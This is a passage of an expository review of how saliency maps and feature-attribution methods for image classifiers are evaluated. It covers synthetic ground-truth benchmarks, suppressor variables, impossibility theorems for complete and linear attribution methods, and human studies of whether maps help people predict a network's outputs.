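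In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used a known answer to test the scores used to rate saliency methods, instead of the methods themselves. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. These six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background could not predict the class. The test images had backgrounds the networks had never seen. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, and the researchers took the shape's pixels as the ground truth.

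They then made maps with ten methods on four networks and checked which scores rose and fell with the maps' similarity to the ground truth. Average Drop, a common score that measures how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted areas remain, tracked this similarity least well. A map that marks the whole picture gets a perfect Average Drop. Their own score, ARCC, tracked it best. ARCC combines ROAD with a reward for small highlighted areas and a check that the map stays the same when the rest of the image is hidden. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

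Because the backgrounds are shared, it is reasonable to count a highlighted background as an error. The network may still use only part of the shape, since one corner may be enough to tell a square from a circle. The dataset also contains very small shapes, so a score that rewards small highlighted areas may agree with the ground truth partly because of their size.

### From toy images to photographs

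Yang and Kim accept that success on artificial images does not guarantee success on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. SMERF's results with stadium backgrounds support this, because the maps got worse as the images became more natural. But Hesse and colleagues found that their results were largely unaffected by real backgrounds and textured parts.

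The two findings are compatible because the scores treat the background differently. SMERF measures the share of all importance that falls on the right objects, so any importance in the background lowers the score. The correctness score in FunnyBirds compares only the parts of the bird with one another. A cluttered photograph may therefore make a map harder to read without changing how the map ranks the parts.

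An artificial test can also be harder than a test on photographs in some respects. Integrated gradients with a black baseline fails in AttributionLab partly because the network responds to exact shades. A failure is most convincing when it appears in several tests that were built differently. The most consistent result is that maps can often locate a single decisive object but rank or separate several pieces of evidence poorly, as both SMERF and FunnyBirds found with trained networks.

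### What the model uses and what predicts the label

All these tests need a definition of the right answer, and there are two candidates. A feature may count as important because the model uses it or because it is related to the label in the data. A small example separates the two. Let $s$ be a signal that determines the label, and let $n$ be noise that is independent of it. The model receives two inputs:

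$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad \text{label} = s$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. If signal and noise have equal variance, the best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone leaves half of the variance in $s$ unexplained. Although $x_2$ is independent of the label, it improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in $x_1$. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

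Something similar could happen in a photograph of a skin lesion. The brightness of the lesion depends on both the lesion and the lighting, while a patch of healthy skin shows the lighting alone. A good network might subtract the brightness of the healthy skin from that of the lesion, and so use the healthy skin even though it contains no sign of disease.

If $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, then $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1. In this example, both inputs average zero and the baseline is zero.

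| Method | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, missing input replaced by its average | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, missing input estimated from the other one | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The last row assumes normally distributed values with equal variation in signal and noise. The expected output is 1.5 when only $x_1$ is known and 0 when only $x_2$ is known. Adding $x_2$ changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ if it comes second, for an average of −0.25. All four methods give importance to $x_2$. So does a removal test of the kind used in FunnyBirds, since setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3.

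Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues regard this as an error. They hold that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label, because people assume the evidence lies in the highlighted area. A doctor who sees healthy skin highlighted may look for disease there, and a scientist may report a discovery that the data do not support. By this standard, common attribution methods produce false alarms even when they describe the model correctly.

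The reply is that a map should explain the model. A shadow on the healthy skin changes the output, so a map that left this area out would hide a weakness in the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the two notions of ground truth and choose the model's behaviour, even when the model relies on undesirable correlations. Faithfulness, as used so far, also requires a map to mark $x_2$.

Zhou and colleagues argue that methods meant to show what contributes to performance should give no importance to features unrelated to the label, because any reliance on such features harms performance. This holds for their example, a white border added to images at random, but not for a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label but still makes the model more accurate.

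A map of the model cannot satisfy both standards. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent in a second dataset and the label is $x_1 - x_2$, the best model is again $f = x_1 - x_2$, but now $x_2$ is related to the label. The plain gradient and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline depend only on the function and the input, so they produce the same map for both datasets. A user has to examine the data to learn whether $x_2$ is related to the label.

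## What can be proved about attribution methods

A mathematical proof about attribution methods can cover every model of a given kind, while an experiment covers only the models and images tested. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some common questions about a model. These include how the output responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision (algorithmic recourse).

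### Completeness and linearity

The proof applies to attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, already mentioned for integrated gradients: the attributions $\phi_i(f, x)$ add up to the output minus its baseline value, $f(x) - f(x')$. If the method uses many baseline images, the average output over them replaces $f(x')$. A method is linear if the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions:

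$$\phi_i(f + g, x) = \phi_i(f, x) + \phi_i(g, x)$$

The theorem needs linearity only for additive models, which have the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. For these models, the theorem requires pixel $i$ to get the attribution it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. By completeness, this attribution is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear and complete. In a table comparing many methods, Sarpong and Commey also list DeepLIFT and LRP as both. They list the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, occlusion and RISE as linear but not complete, and guided backpropagation as neither. LIME is complete only under certain conditions. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero, so its finished map is not linear, although the table lists the method as linear. For example, if a cell has the value 1 for one score and −1 for another before this step, the two finished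 maps add up to 1 at that cell, while the map of the summed score shows 0.

### Reading a map as a test

Readers of a saliency map usually draw a conclusion about the model, such as "the score will change if this pixel gets slightly darker". Bilodeau and colleagues treat this inference as a test between two hypotheses. One is that the model is sensitive, meaning that a small change to the pixel changes the output, and the other is that no such change affects the output.

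Let $T$ be the probability that the reader answers "sensitive" after seeing the map. The detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are the guaranteed rates over all the models in each group:

$$D = \inf_{f\ \text{sensitive}} T(\phi(f,x)), \qquad F = \sup_{f\ \text{flat}} T(\phi(f,x))$$

With a useful map, $D$ could be close to 1 and $F$ close to 0. Someone who ignores the map and answers "sensitive" 70% of the time has $D = F = 0.7$. By the theorem, $D \le F$ for every complete and linear method and every way of reading its maps, provided the class of possible models is rich enough. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

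### The one-pixel example

An image with one pixel shows why. The pixel has the value 1 and the baseline is 0. The table compares four possible models.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $k(x) = \min(2x, 3-2x)$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $r(x) = \min(2x, 2-2x)$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

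Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so $f$ and $g$ both get 1. Yet slightly darkening the pixel lowers the output of $f$ and does not change the output of $g$. Model $k$ also gets 1, although its output rises when the pixel gets darker, so a positive attribution does not show the direction of the effect. Model $r$ gets 0 although its output responds strongly to the pixel.

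If the output is a probability, the model cannot be $k$, because $k$ exceeds 1 partway. Models $f$ and $g$ are still possible, and they are enough to show that the test fails.

### How the proof extends to many pixels

The general argument builds an additive model with any desired map and any desired behaviour near the image. Take the brightness values within a distance $\delta$ of $x_i$ as the neighbourhood of pixel $i$. The baseline must fall outside this neighbourhood with some probability $q > 0$. The construction then has five steps:

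1. Choose how $f_i$ behaves inside the neighbourhood, for example rising, falling or flat.
2. Choose the attribution $a_i$ that the pixel should receive.
3. Give $f_i$ a constant value $c$ outside the neighbourhood. Its average over the baseline is then $I + qc$, where $I$ is the part that comes from inside.
4. Set $c = (f_i(x_i) - I - a_i)/q$, which makes the attribution exactly $a_i$.
5. Repeat this for every pixel and add up the functions.

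A continuous model needs short sloping pieces to join the parts. These change the value of $c$ but not the argument, and a large enough ReLU network can represent the result. Every map can therefore come from either a sensitive model or a flat one. A reader who sees only the map cannot tell which, so $D$ cannot exceed $F$. Taking absolute values, smoothing the map or changing its colours does not help, because the two models produce identical maps to begin with.

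Bilodeau and colleagues started from failures of attribution methods already seen in experiments. They proved that some failures follow from completeness and linearity themselves, so better settings cannot prevent them.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. For $f$ and $g$, one extra run at 0.9 is enough to answer the question.

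With more pixels, a tester can draw $n$ random changes of the permitted size and run the model on each. If a share $p$ of such changes would affect the output, the tester will miss them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, 300 runs bring this below 5%. No number of runs can rule out an effect that occurs for a small enough share of changes.

The number of model runs needed depends on the question and on the guarantee required. If each pixel needed its own 300 runs, checking all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image would take about 15 million runs, compared with 20 to 300 steps for a whole map from integrated gradients. Querying is therefore better for testing a specific suspicion than for surveying the whole image, and a map may still help decide which pixels to query.

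Small changes keep the altered image close to the original, but finding out what the model would do without a whole object again requires deciding what to put in its place.

### How far the theorem reaches

Both $D$ and $F$ are worst-case rates. Networks trained on photographs are not chosen to defeat their saliency maps, and in most of them large attributions may go with strong local effects. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but any average depends on which models are assumed to be likely. If nearly all networks behaved like $f$, a reader who answered "sensitive" would usually be right, but mainly from knowing this about networks rather than from reading the map.

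The theorem also concerns changes too small to reach the baseline. In the one-pixel case, an attribution of 1 proves that the output changes somewhere between 0 and 1, but an attribution of 0 doesn't settle whether it does, as $r$ shows. Even a positive attribution is harder to interpret when pixels interact. In the two-pixel function from the first section, integrated gradients gives each pixel 0.5, although removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

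The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. It gives $f$ a slope of 1 and $g$ a slope of 0, which is correct for very small changes but can fail for larger ones. At $x = 0.51$ the slope of $g$ is also 0, but darkening the pixel by 0.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.82.

Occlusion and LIME are also incomplete, and they too give $f$ and $g$ the same score, because they compare the output only at the pixel's original and baseline values.

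Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. This summary goes beyond the proof, since in the one-pixel example integrated gradients and SHAP agree perfectly and both fail to distinguish the models.

### When a map carries information

Some knowledge of the model can make an attribution informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from all the models that a user considers possible. The prediction for one input rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it has a positive probability of ruling out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone would have allowed.

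By this definition, the plain gradient is uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function. A limit on the size of the slope does not help, because the slope could still change immediately beside the input. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit $\beta$ on how fast the slope can change. For one pixel with slope $s$, a change of $\delta$ in its value then satisfies

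$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - s\delta| \le \tfrac12\beta\delta^2$$

With $s = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the output must rise by between 0.09 and 0.11. An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit because its slope can jump. This gives a theoretical reason to use the smoother networks discussed earlier, although smoothness helps little if $\beta$ is very large or unknown.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The negative results hold even if the user collects explanations for any finite number of inputs.

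The theorems are written for tabular data, and the paper leaves their consequences for image classifiers to future work. The main results assume that data can fall anywhere in the input space. Photographs don't meet this assumption, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Such dependence can make attributions even less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, two features are always equal, and SHAP becomes uninformative even for simple functions on a grid. Its values depend partly on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur.

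Günther and colleagues still consider explanations reasonable aids for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their definition concerns what a user can exclude with certainty, and they leave open what many explanations might make probable.

### Limits that come from correlated features

According to a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which means that several models fit the data about equally well but use it differently.

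Suppose that one model relies more on pixel A and an equally accurate one relies more on pixel B. A faithful ranking puts A first for the first model and B first for the second, while a stable ranking, as the term is used here, is the same for both models. No complete ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of pixels, not that the attributions add up to a total. The core argument takes four lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

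Neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated, so the result is relevant to images. However, it restricts only rankings meant to hold across several models. A user who wants to explain one network can give up this stability and keep faithfulness.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews another set of proofs, about the suppressor variables described in the previous section. Like the methods in that section's example, LRP, LIME and a removal test called pixel flipping assign importance to these variables.

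### The defence that attributions share out credit

Defenders of attribution methods can accept the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues but deny that it reveals a fault. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) treats Shapley values and integrated gradients as ways of allocating credit. Integrated gradients takes the difference between two inputs' scores and divides it among the features. By that standard, giving $f$ and $g$ the same attribution is correct, because in both models the pixel accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

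*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) likewise separates SHAP, which explains a prediction relative to a background distribution, from counterfactual explanations, which concern moving from one input to another. Sarpong and Commey extend the point by tracing many known failures of attribution methods to users asking a question the method was not designed to answer.

This defence accurately describes what the methods calculate, but it gives up much of what people want from a map. Günther and colleagues argue that users naturally draw conclusions about other inputs. A doctor may read a SHAP value as a guide to what would happen if a treatment changed the highlighted feature, but a division of credit does not support that conclusion.

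The credit that integrated gradients gives each input depends on the baseline it is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ as an example. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each input gets 0.5. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, since only the second differs from the baseline.

SHAP has a similar ambiguity, although its supporters often justify it by a theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying certain conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the rule can be applied to a model in many ways, with very different results. Suppose $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with an average of 0 and a current value of 1. Replacing a missing input with its average attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Estimating it from the other input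 attributes 0.5 to each, although the model never uses $x_2$.

### The reporting checklist of 2026

Because such choices determine the answer, Sarpong and Commey propose that every study using attributions report ten items, in three groups:

| Group | What a study should state |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed; the baseline |
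| Method | How missing features are filled in; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties the method has; the approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Evidence | The result of a randomisation test; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that may apply |

They also suggest what to do when a study finds that two methods disagree. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then compare their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then estimate each method's approximation error. They should report a substantive disagreement only if these match.

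The checklist would make published maps easier to reproduce and compare, but it does not make an attribution informative about nearby images. The item on mathematical properties could even give false reassurance. Sarpong and Commey describe a preference for complete methods in biomedical applications, but completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the right total. None of the ten items covers the conclusion the user intends to draw from the map, which Bilodeau and colleagues want researchers to specify first.

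## Whether people can predict the model from its maps

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new image. Researchers use this idea to test whether saliency maps help people understand a model. In forward simulation, participants study a model's outputs alongside its maps and then predict its output on other images.

### How the test works

An experiment usually has three steps:

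1. In training, participants see a set of images with the model's output for each. Some groups also see saliency maps.
2. In the test, they see new images without the output and predict what it will be.
3. The researchers count a prediction as right if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

If $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for test image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the participant's prediction, the score over $N$ images is

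$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)\big]$$

If a model names 90% of animals correctly, a participant can predict 90% of its outputs by naming the animal in each picture, without knowing anything about the model. Researchers therefore often pick test images so that the model is wrong on about half of them.

Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. But a participant can sometimes do better without understanding the model. If the model answers "yes" on 70% of the test images, someone who always predicts "yes" scores 70%.

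To test whether maps help, researchers need a group that sees the same images and outputs without maps, because people can learn a lot from outputs alone. Another group should see maps unrelated to the model, since any extra picture might make participants pay more attention.

Some experiments also show participants the map for the test image. This is closer to how people use maps, but the map may reveal the model's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a map that highlights the upper half of the picture whenever the model detects a bird and the lower half otherwise. Participants could predict every output from such a map without learning which features the model uses.

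### A small gain with cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would label a photograph as containing a cat or a horse. Each participant judged 14 photographs and, for each one, could study 12 similar training images: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had found one that wasn't there.

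The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. One group saw only the example images and their outcomes, a second also saw LRP maps of the examples, a third saw the network's class scores, and a fourth saw both. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to judge.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without maps ($p = 0.045$). Over 14 photographs, this difference is less than one extra correct answer. The class scores had no significant effect on accuracy, and participants were about equally confident in all four groups.

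The network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, six correctly and four by mistake. Someone who predicted "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above the participants' average with or without maps. Participants did not know this proportion, although the network had also classified nine of every 12 examples as containing the animal.

Most wrong predictions came from overestimating the network. Participants expected it to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues report higher accuracy in predicting the network's errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, but these figures probably describe only the groups with maps. If so, maps raised accuracy on misses from about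 30% to 44% and made almost no difference to correct detections. The researchers caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

Maps had a larger effect on what participants noticed. Things a map can mark, such as legs or outlines, made up 83.9% of the features that participants with maps said the network was sensitive to, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps. Participants without maps mentioned background and colour more often. Colour and contrast belong to the whole image, like the sepia tone in the LIME example, so maps may draw attention away from a real cause of the network's errors.

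### Where maps help and where they do not

One network and two kinds of animal are a narrow basis for a verdict. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for three different tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned a shortcut and relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images.
- **Leaves.** The network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
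- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused these two classes, and was again wrong on half of the images.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. They could look back at the first five while predicting, but saw no maps of the new images. One group never saw a map, and another saw maps of visually conspicuous areas that a program had computed without using the network. The other six groups each saw maps from one attribution method. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the three rounds.

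| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

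On the husky and wolf task, people predicted the model significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map. On the leaf task, they did so with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. No method helped on the fox task. Maps unrelated to the network brought no clear gain on any task, so the improvements did not come merely from having another picture to look at.

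Colin and colleagues summarise each method by its utility, the accuracy with maps divided by the accuracy without them:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

On the husky and wolf task, Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34. Utilities from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible value depends on how well people do without maps. On the leaf task, even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.33.

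The researchers suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. When a map marks the snow behind a husky, the viewer learns something unexpected that is easy to put into words, but when it marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still does not know whether the ears' shape, colour or size matters. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were. This fits the explanation, but the three tasks also differed in their networks, images and how much participants already knew.

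Maps can also be redundant when people have already seen examples of the model's successes and errors. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 people could predict a network that detects vehicles in driving scenes, before and after training. During training, all participants saw the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, but only one group saw maps. Training made both groups better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output (counterfactual simulation). The maps had no detectable extra benefit, and neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss.

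Qi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, then compared how far the detector's confidence fell when they deleted the areas participants had looked at and when they deleted the areas the saliency maps marked. They found no significant difference. This suggests that the maps had little to add because participants already looked at the parts of the vehicles that mattered to the detector. By contrast, few people would expect a network to recognise a husky by the ground it stands on.

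### Choosing between maps of the same image

In another version of the test, participants compare several maps of one photograph. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants four maps, each for a different possible class, without naming the classes. Participants had to choose the map for the class that the network predicted, and also the map for the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. There was no group without maps, because participants without maps or class names would have had no basis for choosing.

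HIVE comprised 19 studies with 50 participants each, some of them on networks that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training images. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produced heatmaps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches, so it produces a heatmap for each class as it calculates its prediction. The table gives the share of trials in which participants identified the network's prediction.

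| Images and maps | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps. They did so in about half of the trials at best, because the maps looked too similar for people to compare them reliably.

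The Grad-CAM results on birds show that predicting the network's output is different from knowing the right answer. When the network was wrong, participants identified its prediction in 53.6% of trials but the true species in only 26.4%, close to chance. In a separate task, they saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

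Im and colleagues studied the effect of showing maps during the test. Their participants, who had experience with machine learning, had to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's classification of it as a train or a bus. Accuracy was 56.9% without maps. With Grad-CAM, it was 63.1% when participants saw maps only in training and 58.3% when they also saw them in the test. Even when participants saw artificial maps designed to reveal the answer in both phases, accuracy reached only 68.1%.

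None of these differences was significant, and the percentages suggest that each group had only about six people. Participants would have benefited from knowing that blurring did not change the model's answer when that answer was "no train or bus". This rule appeared in 83.3% of the comments by people without maps, but in only 12.5% of those by people who had seen SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Participants who had maps in the test mostly described reading each map, while many who had them only in training said they compared the photograph with similar examples.

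### Three methods and twelve classes

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared human performance, trust and computed scores in one experiment. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The network was a ResNet-50, and the images came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

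For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network would classify correctly. They then judged which of six further photographs the network would get right. The table lists their average errors, followed by the seven computed scores. Monotonicity is the correlation between pixels' importance and the network's confidence as those pixels are added back to the image. Entropy and sparseness are meant to measure how concise a map is, and sensitivity measures how unstable it is.

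| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated class accuracy, in percentage points | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
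| Sparseness score | Lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Share of importance inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven computed scores, but participants did best with Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM group estimated class accuracy significantly more closely than both other groups. On single images, it did significantly better than the LIME group but not the guided backpropagation group. The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the maps or the network, or in their satisfaction with the explanations, so participants' opinions would not have shown which maps helped most.

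The differences between methods are small and may be partly due to how the maps were drawn. The photograph was clearly visible under the Grad-CAM heatmap, faint in the LIME picture, and absent from the guided backpropagation picture. All participants also saw the original photograph above the map, which reduces this problem.

More importantly, the experiment had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show that any of them helped. An error rate of 37% is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing, but if the network were right on 70% of the photographs, someone who always answered "correct" would be wrong only 30% of the time. The estimates of class accuracy have the same problem. If the true values were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, answering 75% every time would be off by 12.5 points on average, less than the 18.1 points with Grad-CAM.

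### Do better scores mean better understanding?

Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants made better estimates for classes whose maps had better computed scores. They ran 21 analyses, one for each combination of score and method, and found a significant relationship in 12. Better scores went with better estimates in only five of these, and with worse estimates in seven. Estimates were better for classes whose maps had a larger share of importance inside the object's box for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and a better deletion score for guided backpropagation and LIME. For Grad-CAM and LIME, estimates were also better for classes with less stable maps.

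These relationships are less certain than they appear from their $p$-values. All participants in a group saw the same 12 classes, so each analysis rests on only 12 sets of maps, however many people looked at them. Some classes may also be easier to judge for reasons unrelated to their maps, and the analyses allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. The two measures of conciseness also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation is the most concise method by entropy but the least concise by the sparseness score, so one of the scales may be reversed.

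Other experiments also found that computed scores are poor guides to usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared utility with the deletion score across their methods and tasks and found no clear relationship, or perhaps a weak negative one. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM maps located the object, using the pointing game, its energy-based version and IoU. These scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in a prediction.

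In a small pilot study, explanations that are faithful by design showed no sign of being easier to use than Grad-CAM. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) introduces IsoPartFormer, a classifier that divides a bird into parts and computes the evidence for each part, or pair of parts, from those pixels alone. The class score is the exact sum of this evidence. The pilot had 33 participants and used tasks adapted from HIVE. Participants identified the true species in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer and 40.4% with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.81$). When they judged whether a single prediction was correct, their average accuracy over right and wrong predictions was 53.4% with IsoPartFormer and 64.6% with Grad-CAM. Each figure comes from only 99 responses, and the two explanations belonged to different classifiers.

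Comparing saliency methods cannot show whether faithfulness matters to users, because the methods' maps also differ in sharpness, colour and how much of the image they cover. To test this, an experimenter would have to make maps that look alike and differ only in how faithful they are.

### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using line graphs instead of images. Each graph showed a time series of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added at a random position. A peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The researchers assigned the classes by this rule, without a trained classifier, but told participants that an AI had made the decisions.

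A heatmap over the graph marked the region that supposedly decided the class. Participants needed it to find the right peak or valley, because the random part of the graph had others of similar size. The heatmap did not show which class to choose, so participants could not answer from it alone.

The 200 participants were divided into four groups. In the first group, the heatmap lay over the correct region. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped the correct one. They kept colour, smoothness and noise the same. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs with feedback and then of 20 more without it, with heatmaps shown throughout. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used.

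| Overlap with the correct region | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Chance accuracy was 0.5. Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% and 55% overlap than with a fully correct heatmap (100%). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017.

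Baer and colleagues ruled out a further drop in accuracy of 0.10 or more between 70% and 55% overlap, and interpret the whole pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100%. However, accuracy at 70% was so close to chance that it could hardly have fallen further. Guessing on 20 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11 between participants, not much less than in the two lowest groups.

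Of the 51 people shown the fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split that the group's average obscures. Of those 23, 12 named the correct rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to make the right choice without being able to explain it. The opposite problem also occurred, as 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap and not the graph beneath it.

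Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although their predictions were hardly better than guesses in both cases.

If two regions of equal size share a fraction $p$ of their length, their IoU is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

An overlap of 70% therefore corresponds to an IoU of 0.54, which is higher than most saliency maps' scores against regions marked by people. But the model may not have used those regions, so these scores do not show that most saliency maps are too inaccurate to help.

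The exact percentages may not carry over to images for other reasons too. People have knowledge about the contents of photographs that they didn't have about these graphs. If a heatmap shifts from a dog's head to its neck, a viewer can still guess that the network responded to the dog. Errors in real maps may also be scattered or systematic, whereas here the whole region moved to one side. The simulated AI also followed the true rule without error, so a heatmap that correctly showed what the AI used also showed what mattered for the task. This isn't the case when a network uses a shortcut.

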